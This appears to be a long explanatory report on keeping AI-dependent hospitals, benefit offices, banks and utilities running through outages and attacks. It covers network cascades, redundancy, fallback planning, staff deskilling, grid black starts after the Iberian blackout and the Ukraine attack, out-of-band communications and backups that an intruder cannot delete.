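A single network would have stopped at 40%. In general, a single network keeps a large connected group as long as p is above 1/a, which is 25% here. Two interdependent networks need p above about 2.46/a, or 61%. The pair also fails with less warning. A single network's connected group shrinks gradually to nothing as p falls, while the pair still has about 31% of its nodes working just above the threshold and loses them all just below it.

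Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs, the few nodes with many links, make a single network more resistant to random failures but make two networks that depend on each other more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and fail when that node fails.

The model leaves out some protections that real infrastructure has, such as batteries for many servers, manual operation of some stations, and repairs made during the cascade. It also leaves out load, which can make failures worse. When a real power line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload them, even if everything is still connected. Later models, some of which appear in the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), add redistributed flows and specially reinforced nodes. Because the original model omits these factors, its 61% figure is not a forecast for any actual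 grid. The model is more useful for finding loops of dependence, and AI may create new ones. If grid operators came to rely on an AI service to balance supply and demand, the grid would depend on a data centre that itself needs power from the grid.

### Can a backup make things worse?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding backups can make a system less secure. Many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and Sagan described three ways in which extra guards might reduce security.

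Adding a backup can increase risk because each new component may bring a fault that destroys the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Suppose an aircraft can fly on a single engine, and on each flight an engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of starting a fire that destroys the aircraft. These numbers are invented and far worse than real ones. With one engine, the chance of disaster is about 1.01%. With two, it drops to 0.03%. A third engine brings no improvement, and a fourth raises the risk to 0.04%, because by then nearly all the danger comes from fire. Similarly, each guard added to a security team might be an insider who helps the attackers.

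Sagan also expected shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others are watching, and overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer takes more risks. In a hospital, a nurse who sees that two AI models agree may stop examining the patient closely, and managers may decide that with two models they need fewer nurses.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards influence one another but showed how much the conclusion depends on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, every additional guard lowers the effectiveness of each one by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force was then far more effective and never collapsed. With a 5% reduction, its effectiveness approached 100%.

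He also pointed to ways a larger guard force can improve security. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and a larger force gives them a reason to stay. A force of twenty could probably withstand a single traitor who might be fatal to a force of five. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task.

Other critics thought that Sagan had exaggerated the dangers, or questioned whether guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. Ghaffarzadegan tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation. In it, insiders made security worse as the force grew, and shirking aggravated this. Overcompensation didn't backfire by itself but left the system more exposed to insiders. The simulation used no data on real guards, so it shows only that Sagan's reasoning is consistent. Measuring forces of different sizes in mock attacks, as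 Bunn proposed, would better show which effect is larger.

Sagan's warning seems to apply most strongly to backups that need access to something valuable. Each extra AI company that can read a hospital's patient records gives thieves another place to steal them from, while a printed triage chart adds no such risk.

### Attackers look for what the systems share

The beta-factor model describes accidents. Its probabilities are averages over faults that occur regardless of the damage they do, whereas an attacker chooses a fault for the damage it will do. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed together on 0.13% of random inputs. Someone who had found one of those inputs could send it repeatedly, and the programs that shared the fault would fail every time, so the 0.13% rate would be of little use for predicting failures under attack.

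Attackers can also choose when to strike. A generator that is out of service for two days a year is unavailable only about 0.5% of the time, but an attacker can wait for those two days. An intruder may also disable the backup a month before touching the main system. Bunn notes that defences against intelligent people are harder to design than defences against random hazards, because an attacker may think of something that the designers didn't. Nuclear sites therefore use "red teams", groups of staff or contractors who play the attackers.

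Diversity still helps, since an attacker who wants to stop both systems has to find two weaknesses. But it makes records that both systems hold less secure, because an attacker can read them by breaking into either one. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each of two unrelated systems, the chance of stopping both is 1%, but the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

Planners who fear attack should judge each shared weakness mainly by how hard it would be for an attacker to find and use, and only secondarily by how often it has caused failures in the past. For example, an administrator's password that works on both systems may never have caused an outage, but it could still be the first thing an attacker looks for.

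### What to make different, and what it costs

Engineers already have rules for reducing β. Jones recommends different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation and shielding, and no shared control, power or location. The table applies these rules to a service that uses AI and adds a rule about staff.

| Make different | Shared cause it reduces | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One company's outage, bad update or withdrawal | Two contracts and two sets of procedures; work to confirm that both don't resell the same model |
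| Design | The same mistake in both systems; one attack that works on both | Building and testing twice; somebody to decide when the systems disagree |
| Location | Fire, flood, regional blackout | A second site; keeping data in step over a distance |
| Power source | Failure of the local grid | Generators or batteries, fuel, and regular tests under full load |
| Staff | One person's error, absence or betrayal; loss of manual skills | A second trained team; paid hours of practice without the software |

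Of the options in the table, design used to cost the most, because writing N versions of a program costs roughly N times as much as writing one. Coding agents have made writing them much cheaper, as Shape of Code points out, but the organisation still has to test and maintain each version.

The small services behind both systems are the easiest dependencies to overlook. SiliconANGLE's *From resilience to survivability* (2026) lists several that main and backup systems often share, including the login service, the internet's address directory, the tools that install updates and the operations team. The article builds on an announcement by Equinix, which sells data-centre space for separate backup systems, so its case for buying a complete parallel environment deserves some caution. A hospital can list the services its own systems share before spending anything on equipment, using only staff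 time.

A hospital can partly separate its two systems at almost no cost by installing each update on one and waiting a few days before installing it on the other. This would protect the second system from a faulty file like CrowdStrike's, if the supplier lets customers delay such files. But during those days the second system remains exposed to any weakness the update repairs.

Practised nurses with a printed chart share very little with triage software. They are less independent of it if they learned triage by watching the software, because they may have learned its mistakes.

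## How can a service that depends on AI keep running without it?

A hospital whose nurses practise triage by hand has a fallback for that task, but it may not have decided what staff should do if any AI tools it uses to read scans, schedule operations or order drugs stop working. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a five-step method for making these decisions. Shelby, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, wrote it for British and European financial firms, but most of it would also suit a hospital or a water company.

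British regulators already require financial firms to identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the longest or largest disruption they can accept. Firms must show that they can stay within this tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The European Union has similar rules, and both sets cover AI like any other technology. Shelby argues that many firms still leave AI out because one department checks whether a model is accurate and fair, another plans for outages, and the two rarely share records. A model can therefore pass every check and still be impossible to replace. Shelby's five steps are only a proposal. He illustrates them with three invented cases and reports no trial at a real firm.

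### Finding the dependencies

The method begins with a list of every AI component that each service relies on, including models the organisation built itself and models it reaches over the internet. The components easiest to miss are those inside products bought for another purpose, and those in workflows that a team automated without telling whoever keeps the list.

Countries have the same problem. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports that there is limited knowledge of where British infrastructure uses AI, and no widely adopted way to assess how that use affects resilience. RAND Europe is developing an assessment method with the UK's AI Security Institute, using evidence mainly from energy and water. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, the trade body techUK asks the government to map where operators use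 AI and who is responsible for it.

The list should also cover what the AI needs, to reveal circular dependencies like the one between a power grid and a data centre. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that AI depends on water and telecommunications as well as power. A water company might discover that its forecasting model runs in a data centre cooled by the company's own water.

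### Sorting them into tiers

Shelby then asks how much each service would suffer without the AI, and how easily the organisation could replace it. A dependency is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort and delay, "degradable" if the service could continue at a lower level without AI, and "irreducible" if nothing else can do the job. These judgements produce four tiers. The examples for Tiers 1 and 2 are Shelby's.

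| Tier | Importance and substitutability | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, irreducible | A bank's model for spotting suspicious payments, after the bank has scrapped its old rules | Tell the board; seek assurances from the provider; plan an exit; work to make the model replaceable |
| 2 | High, degradable or substitutable | A customer-service assistant, with a staffed call centre behind it | Set a tolerance for working without the AI; rehearse the switch |
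| 3 | Low, irreducible | A tool that finds trends in years of recorded calls | Contain it and check that it doesn't become important |
| 4 | Low, substitutable | A tool that drafts meeting notes | Ordinary monitoring |

A dependency can change tier without any change to the AI. When the bank deletes its old payment rules, the model that replaced them moves from Tier 2 to Tier 1. The customer-service assistant makes the same move if managers shrink the call centre until it can't take all the calls.

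Shelby admits that the sorting depends on judgement, so two managers could put the same tool in different tiers. He suggests that a future score could be based on the time and effort needed to replace a tool. An organisation could start by writing down how many days it thinks a replacement would take, then test that estimate.

### Deciding when a model has failed

Impact tolerances usually measure how long a service is down. But an AI model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. Shelby calls this silent degradation. In his example, a lender starts serving a new group of customers. Its credit model still scores every application on time, so every measure of availability looks healthy, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new group.

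He therefore wants organisations to decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as failed. They can check its accuracy by regularly testing it on cases with known answers. Suppose a hospital tests its triage model on a fresh sample of 200 past cases every night and switches to nurses if the model gets fewer than 190 right. A model that is right 97% of the time will miss this target by chance about one night in 25. Waiting for two bad nights in a row would reduce false alarms to less than one a year, but would leave a failed model in use for an extra day.

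Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is harder for a model that runs on the provider's computers, because the provider may change it without notice. The nightly test can still show that the answers have changed, but not why.

### When a fallback exists only on paper

Shelby's main claim in his fourth step, the fallback doctrine, is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". He applies this especially to human oversight, which organisations often name as their protection against AI failure. It protects them only if enough people are available, can still do the job without the AI, and practise often enough. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional", and the dependency is irreducible even if the fallback is documented.

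He offers no data on how often written fallbacks fail. His point about staff hardly needs any, since a triage plan only works if there are people to carry it out. It is harder to say how much practice is enough. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They want resilience measures in place now, before changes become too costly. For manual work, this means deciding which skills to keep before the last people who have them leave.

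The fifth step is to assess providers instead of individual tools. In Shelby's example, one company's model runs a customer-service assistant, several internal tools and a system that reads new customers' documents. The organisation might rate each of these as low risk, but it would lose them all at once if the provider became unavailable, so it should plan for that.

### Choosing a fallback

An organisation can replace a lost model with another AI model, a simpler system that follows fixed rules, people, or a reduced service. Shelby gives no switching times or costs for these options, and both will vary by service. The entries below are rough judgements that an organisation should replace with its own measurements.

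| Fallback | Switching time | Capacity | Cost | What it may share with the lost AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI model | Minutes if staff have already connected and tested it; weeks if they start looking during the outage | Up to normal, if the provider has reserved enough | A second contract and repeated testing | Data centre, login service, government order, and many of the same mistakes |
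| Rule-based system | Minutes to hours, if somebody has kept the rules up to date | Normal volume, but with cruder decisions | Low to moderate; somebody must maintain it | Databases and network |
| Manual operation | An hour or more to call in staff; months to hire and train them | Usually well below normal | High; wages and paid practice | Records, building and transport |
| Reduced service | Minutes, once somebody with authority decides | Below normal by design | Little in advance; the cost falls on people who wait or go without | Whatever handles the cases it keeps |

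Switching providers is fastest if the organisation's own software sends every request through one small program that can forward it to either provider. Shelby recommends this and advises against using features that only one provider offers. Even with such a program, instructions written for one model may work badly with another. The organisation could send 5% of its ordinary cases to the second provider every day to check whether the account works and how good the answers are. The contract has to guarantee that the provider can handle twenty times as many cases on the day of an outage, because the daily test wouldn't show this.

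A rule-based system might hold every payment above a certain amount to a new recipient. It will stop more legitimate payments and miss more fraud than a good model, but its maintainers can read the rules and know what it will do. They have to keep updating the rules after the AI takes over checking payments, since criminals will change their methods.

To run a reduced service, an organization needs to decide in advance which cases to drop and who can order the reduction. Reducing service also works well as a first response because it can start immediately. For example, a hospital can postpone routine appointments while it connects another model or calls in staff.

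### The backlog after the AI returns

Suppose an office receives 1,000 benefit claims a day and decides all of them with AI. Without AI, its staff can decide 600 a day. A five-day outage therefore leaves a backlog of 5 × (1,000 − 600) = 2,000 claims. When the AI returns, the office can decide 1,100 claims a day, but 1,000 new ones still arrive daily, so the backlog shrinks by 100 a day and takes 20 days to clear.

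If D is the length of the outage in days, a the number of cases arriving each day, m the manual capacity and c the capacity after the AI returns, then:

days to clear = D × (a − m) / (c − a)

If staff take claims in the order they arrived, the average wait over the 25 days is one day and the longest is two. Four fifths of the waiting happens after the AI is back. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

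| Change | Backlog | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20 |
| Staff decide nothing on the first day while they switch to manual work | 2,600 | 26 |
| Staff can decide 800 a day by hand | 1,000 | 10 |
| The office can decide 1,200 a day after the AI returns | 2,000 | 10 |
| The office can decide only 1,000 a day after the AI returns | 2,000 | Never |
| The outage lasts 30 days | 12,000 | 120 |

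Being able to process 100 more claims a day after the outage shortens the time needed to clear the backlog as much as processing 200 more a day by hand during it. The office may be able to buy the extra capacity for a few weeks, whereas it has to train and keep manual staff for years. But many other customers of the same AI provider will also have backlogs, and the provider may not have enough spare capacity for everyone.

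The office can also protect urgent claims by deciding them first. If 300 of the 1,000 daily claims are urgent, staff can decide all of them on the day they arrive, and only people with less urgent claims will wait.

An emergency department can't rely on catching up later, so its manual capacity has to cover every urgent patient from the first hour. Electricity and water companies have a similar problem. Pendleton and colleagues note that an AI failure at a bank might cause an unneeded fraud alert, while one in a utility's control system might cut off power or water. Shelby's tiers could help a utility, but it would need much tighter tolerances than most banks.

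### Do people lose the skill?

The figure of 600 claims a day holds only while the staff still have the skills to do the work. Medical researchers have begun to measure whether AI erodes such skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

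The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

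The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 afterwards. Cancers were too rare to compare usefully, with six before and eight afterwards. The study therefore can't show whether patients came to more harm.

The study was also observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier or more tired doctors might have missed more. He also mentions organisational changes that the study didn't measure. He doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and they may instead have changed their habits. *Augmentation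 or erosion?*, a 2026 review that found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, adds that the season or the mix of patients might explain part of the fall. The study's researchers told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that a fall in several centres and among most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour.

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

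| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after using AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This range includes a small decline, but not one as large as in Poland. The comparison with Poland is inexact because the studies counted different growths and the Norwegian doctors judged the size by eye. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

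Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with AI. When an outage starts, staff will have been using AI the day before, so the first days may resemble the Polish clinics more closely. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

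If AI did cause the Polish decline, regular practice may not be enough. Those doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, which is far more practice than most fallback plans would provide. A similar decline in the benefits office could mean staff still processing 600 claims a day but making more mistakes, so a drill should check the decisions as well as count them.

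### How pilots stay in practice

Airlines have had to keep pilots able to fly without autopilots for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. American rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Pilots also train regularly in simulators, where instructors make engines and instruments fail. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow.

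Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reported in 2014 that the pilots' manual flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that a drill should include difficult judgements as well as routine cases.

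The benefits office could copy the airlines by working without AI for one day a month. Each drill would leave 400 claims undecided, and the office would need four days to catch up. It could spread out the backlog by having a few people work by hand each day, but this wouldn't test whether the whole office can switch at once. An emergency department can't make patients wait for a drill, so it would need extra staff that day or a simulator.

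### Does spare staff cancel the savings?

A company usually buys AI partly to employ fewer people, and keeping enough staff to work without it gives up some of that saving. Suppose an office needed 50 people before it had AI and needs ten with it, and one person can decide 20 claims a day by hand. The office would need 30 people to be able to decide 600 claims a day without AI, so the fallback costs 20 of the 40 salaries that AI could have saved.

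While the AI is working, those 20 people could handle appeals or visit claimants, provided that this work can wait during an outage. They could also decide a sample of claims by hand without seeing the AI's answer, which would keep them in practice and provide cases for testing the model. Managers would have to resist cutting these jobs after a few years without an outage. If the office planned to decide only the 300 urgent claims during an outage, 15 people would be enough, and the fallback would cost five salaries.

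Whether the full fallback is worth its price depends on the damage it prevents. At $60,000 a salary, the 20 extra people cost $1.2 million a year. If a long outage has a 5% chance of happening in any year, which is a guess, the fallback has to prevent $24 million of damage per outage to break even. That may be too much to expect if an outage only delays benefit payments, but the fallback could be worth its price if people might die.

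Jackson (2026), in the RAND research paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a more general case for spending on fallbacks. He argues that AI competition is a long race to accumulate benefits, net of losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so well-prepared firms and countries could overtake early leaders. The argument is plausible, but he supports it with theory and four scenarios and does not measure the return on spare staff. A firm that pays for a fallback may also lose customers to cheaper rivals before any outage.

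## How can power, communications and data be restored after a large attack?

A benefits office can decide claims by hand only while it has electricity, working phones and readable records. A large attack could take away all three at once. Recovery planners usually put power, communications and data first, because hospitals, banks, water companies and food suppliers can do little without them. Restarting any one of the three also depends on the other two.

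| To restart | Needs power for | Needs communications for | Needs data for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Pumps and fans in large power stations; motors that move switches | Coordinating control rooms, power stations and repair crews | Maps of the network; equipment settings; control software |
| Phone and internet networks | Masts, exchanges and cooling | Reaching equipment at remote sites | Routing and login records |
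| Data centres | Computers and cooling | Fetching copies from other sites; reaching users | Login records, encryption keys and installation files |

If the grid can't restart without phones and the phones can't work without the grid, both stay down. Engineers avoid this by storing backups that need neither, such as a charged battery, a radio or a printed map of the network. But batteries run out, so grid crews can count on a phone mast with a four-hour battery for only the first four hours of a blackout.

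### Restarting a dead grid

Power stations on a grid must generate as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When they generate too little, their generators slow down and the grid's frequency, normally 50 Hz (cycles per second) in Europe, falls. If it falls too far, protective equipment disconnects power stations to prevent damage, but this makes the shortage worse.

Operators first try to save part of the grid. Automatic switches cut off some customers to reduce demand, which engineers call load shedding. A region may also separate from the rest of the grid and carry on with its own power stations. This is islanding, and it works only if those stations can match the region's demand almost immediately. If the whole grid goes dark, operators need a black start, which means restarting it without help from an outside grid. A typical black start has five steps:

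1. Operators open switches across the dead network, so that the first generator doesn't have to supply everybody.
2. A battery or small diesel generator starts one power station. This is often a hydroelectric station, which needs little more than enough power to open its water gates and magnetise its generator.
3. That station sends power along a line to a larger station, to run its pumps and fans until it can generate.
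4. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks and increase generation to match.
5. Once several islands are running, operators match their frequency, voltage and timing, then join them.

Reconnecting customers takes patience because a small island has little to steady it. Just after operators connect a block of customers, the frequency falls at roughly this rate:

rate = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

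Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the added demand and S the island's generating capacity. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. On an island with 200 megawatts of capacity and an H of 4 seconds, adding 10 megawatts of demand lowers the frequency by about 0.3 Hz a second. The turbines then have about eight seconds to respond before the frequency reaches 47.5 Hz, below which European power stations may disconnect. Adding 100 megawatts leaves only 0.8 seconds, and the island would probably collapse. Reconnected customers also use more power than usual at first, because all their fridges and heaters start together, so 10 megawatts of added demand may come from an area that normally uses five.

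### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal had to restore power after both mainland grids went dark at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Rising voltage in Spain had caused generators to disconnect, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because its designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation.

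The association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2025), published a preliminary timeline of the restoration. The table adds a final entry from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Spanish time | Event | Time since the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France carries power | 11 minutes |
| 13:04 | Connection to Morocco returns | 31 minutes |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations begin a black start | About an hour |
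| 13:35 | Eastern connection to France returns | 1 h 2 min |
| 16:11 | First black-start station in Portugal succeeds | 3 h 38 min |
| 17:26 | Second black-start station in Portugal succeeds | 4 h 53 min |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal returns | 6 h 3 min |
| 21:35 | Southern line between Spain and Portugal returns | 9 h 2 min |
| 00:22 | Portugal completes its transmission grid | 11 h 49 min |
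| About 04:00 | Spain completes its transmission grid | About 15 h 30 min |
| 07:00 | Spain has restored 99.95% of demand | 18 h 27 min |

A transmission grid carries power over long distances, so restoring it doesn't mean that every home has electricity. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A* puts the end of the restoration phase at 14:36 on 29 April, about 26 hours after the blackout. Spain's recovery therefore took 15, 18 or 26 hours, depending on how recovery is defined.

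Spain's recovery was only a partial test of black start, because it began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts later (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). Portugal's only neighbour had no power to share, so Portugal had to restart without outside power. Both of its black-start stations failed at first, and it had no working island for more than three and a half hours.

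Black starts also failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. According to Power Magazine, the official investigation found that small solar plants made the newly restarted sections of the grid ("islands") unstable, because operators could neither see nor control much of the plants' output. Voice links failed at distribution companies and power stations, but the transmission operators' systems kept working.

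The investigators recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training for the companies that have to cooperate, both at least every three years. These recommendations are voluntary, and the investigators have no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. Engineers can also practise restoration on real equipment.

The blackout was severe, but it was a fairly easy test of recovery from an attack. The French grid was running, nobody was trying to stop the repairs, and operators had no reason to suspect that an intruder had falsified the data on their screens. A capable attacker could wait until an island was running and then disconnect its only large generator. Planners who expect an attack should probably treat 15 hours as an optimistic estimate.

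### Switching by hand in Ukraine

Ukraine's power companies had to restore electricity after an attack on 23 December 2015, when intruders used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect parts of the grid. eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber-Attack* reports that three companies lost supply to 225,000 customers. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) says 30 substations at one company were disconnected for three hours, while CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) counts more than 50 substations across all three companies.

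The intruders also tried to delay the repairs. The security institute SANS found that they had cut off the dispatchers' view of the system and wiped control servers. According to research described in C4ISRNET's *Hackers’ methods feel familiar in Ukraine power grid cyberattack*, they also permanently disabled the units that pass commands to the breakers and damaged the terminals that operators would have used to repair those units remotely.

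But the breakers still worked. The companies disconnected infected computers and switched to manual operation (Insurance Journal, 2016), and crews went to the substations to close the breakers by hand. This restored power to customers within hours, although the control centres took months to recover.

Restoring power by hand in Ukraine depended on having breakers that people could work manually, crews who knew how to do it, and an attack small enough for them to handle. If a company has ten crews and each needs half an hour per substation, including the drive, they can visit 50 substations in two and a half hours, but 500 would take 25 hours. The surrounding Ukrainian grid was also still running, so the crews didn't need a black start, which means restarting a grid without outside power. No one knows how well manual restoration would work against AI agents that attacked hundreds of substations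 at once.

Manual control can be too slow when events move quickly. In Spain, operators had spare equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that only about 58% of this capacity was in use at 12:32, and the grid collapsed before operators could connect the rest. The investigators want this equipment to switch automatically. Automatic switching would be faster, and adding a manual control would let crews operate the equipment if the automatic system failed.

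### Limits that software cannot change

Crews can't help if an attacker has already destroyed the equipment. Cyber-informed engineering, a method developed partly at Idaho National Laboratory, is meant to prevent this. Engineers assume that an intruder may gain full control of the software, and they change the physical design so that no command can cause the worst damage. The US president's science advisers, PCAST (2023), similarly asked for ways to keep physical control after digital systems fail.

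A water pump might normally produce a pressure of 6 bar in a pipe that can safely withstand 10. If somebody closes the valve at the far end and runs the pump at full speed, the pressure can reach 14 bar. Software normally prevents this by slowing the pump when the pressure reaches 8 bar. An intruder who controls the software could close the valve, speed up the pump and keep "6 bar" on the operator's screen until the pipe bursts.

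A mechanical relief valve removes this danger. In it, a spring holds a disc over an opening in the pipe, and water pushes on the disc with a force equal to its pressure times the disc's area. For a disc of 5 square centimetres and a limit of 9 bar:

force = 900,000 pascals × 0.0005 square metres = 450 newtons

Engineers therefore set the spring to push with 450 newtons, about the weight of a 46-kilogram object. Above 9 bar, the water lifts the disc and flows back to the tank. The opening has to be large enough to carry the pump's full output. Someone with a spanner could still change the setting, but an intruder on the network couldn't.

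The relief valve protects the pipe, but the intruder can still cut off the water by stopping the pump. The company therefore also needs a manual override. This could be a switch beside the pump that disconnects the motor from the computer and runs it at a fixed speed, along with a dial gauge that works without electricity.

Each physical limit protects only against the danger it was designed for. If a valve slams shut on water moving at 1.5 metres a second, the pressure jumps by the water's density times its speed times the speed of sound in the pipe. This is about 1,000 × 1.5 × 1,200 = 1.8 million pascals, or 18 bar, which may burst the pipe before the relief valve opens. Gears that make the main valve take a minute to close would prevent that. Physical limits also apply to the company's own staff, who couldn't raise the pressure above 9 bar to help firefighters.

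Relief valves are old and well-tested technology. They should work equally well whether a person or an AI sends the dangerous command, because the spring responds only to pressure.

### Phones and radios that share nothing with the normal network

Repair crews need to talk to their control room even when an intruder has disabled the company's network or is reading its email. A separate channel, which engineers call "out-of-band", should share no equipment, power supply or login details with the normal one. It could use handheld radios, satellite phones or the company's own cables.

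Companies often find out during an outage that two of their communication channels share a weakness. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected the data centres of Meta, the owner of Facebook, for about six hours. Engineers couldn't reach the equipment through the normal network or the backup "out-of-band" network, so they had to travel to the sites. Satellite links can share weaknesses too. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, and a German manufacturer lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines.

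A call also needs working equipment at both ends. During the Iberian blackout, a transmission operator with a working phone couldn't reach a power station whose phones had failed. The investigators recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks. Twenty-four hours would have covered the 15 hours that Spain needed to finish restoring its transmission grid. After an attack that destroyed equipment, operators and power stations would need a way to recharge or refuel the backup for days.

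If staff log in to the emergency phone system with their normal passwords, an intruder who has stolen those passwords can lock them out or listen in. Software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording, so an engineer asked by radio to close a breaker also needs a way to check who is speaking, such as a printed list of single-use codes.

A radio channel carries far less information than a computer network. If each substation already has its restart instructions on paper, control room operators can say "Start plan 14" instead of reading out thirty steps.

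### Copies that an intruder cannot delete

Planners describe data recovery by its recovery time, which is how long the system takes to start working again, and its recovery point, which is the moment to which the data are restored. Anything entered after the recovery point is lost. Suppose a hospital copies its records every midnight, an intruder deletes the originals at 18:00 on Monday, and the system is running again at noon on Wednesday. The recovery time is 42 hours, and the recovery point is the start of Monday, so the hospital loses 18 hours of entries.

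More frequent copying reduces the loss, but it may not protect against deletion. A mirrored copy repeats every change within seconds, so an intruder who deletes the original also deletes the mirror. The hospital also needs a copy that the intruder can't reach or can't change. An offline copy is on a tape or disk that staff have unplugged. An unalterable copy stays connected, but the storage system blocks anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting it until a set date. The unalterable copy is quicker to use, but it could still be lost to a flaw in the storage system or a thief in the building.

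The hospital also needs a copy made before the break-in, which may have gone unnoticed for months. If it keeps daily copies for 30 days, also keeping one a month for a year would add only twelve copies.

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya wiped the Danish shipping company Maersk's computers around the world. About 150 servers held the company's directory of users and machines, but they all copied one another and nobody had kept a separate backup. Only one of them survived, in Ghana, because a power cut happened to have taken it offline before the attack. Maersk's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

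The reinstallation matters as much as the copy. If staff load clean data onto a computer that the intruder still controls, the intruder can delete them again. They therefore rebuild trusted machines first:

1. Disconnect the affected network and save evidence of the break-in.
2. Set up a small new network that has no connection to the old one.
3. Install software from the makers' original files, and check digital signatures to confirm that nobody has altered them.
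4. Rebuild the login service with new passwords and encryption keys.
5. Inspect the copied data and load them onto the new machines.
6. Reconnect services a few at a time and watch for signs of the intruder.

Reinstalling an operating system may not remove malicious code from a device's firmware, the built-in program that starts the device. In Ukraine, the intruders corrupted firmware to disable equipment permanently. A company hit by such an attack needs spare devices as well as data backups.

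### South Korea's fire and Estonia's data embassy

On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon stopped more than 600 public systems. About two weeks later, only around a third were running again. The government had copies of many of them elsewhere, but it still had to find and prepare machines to run them.

The fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working documents. It held 858 terabytes, and no copy existed outside the building. Officials said it was too large to back up. This is hard to accept as a purely technical reason, since 48 tapes of 18 terabytes each would have held all of it. Reading so much data could have slowed a busy system, though, and copying it back would have taken about eight days over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

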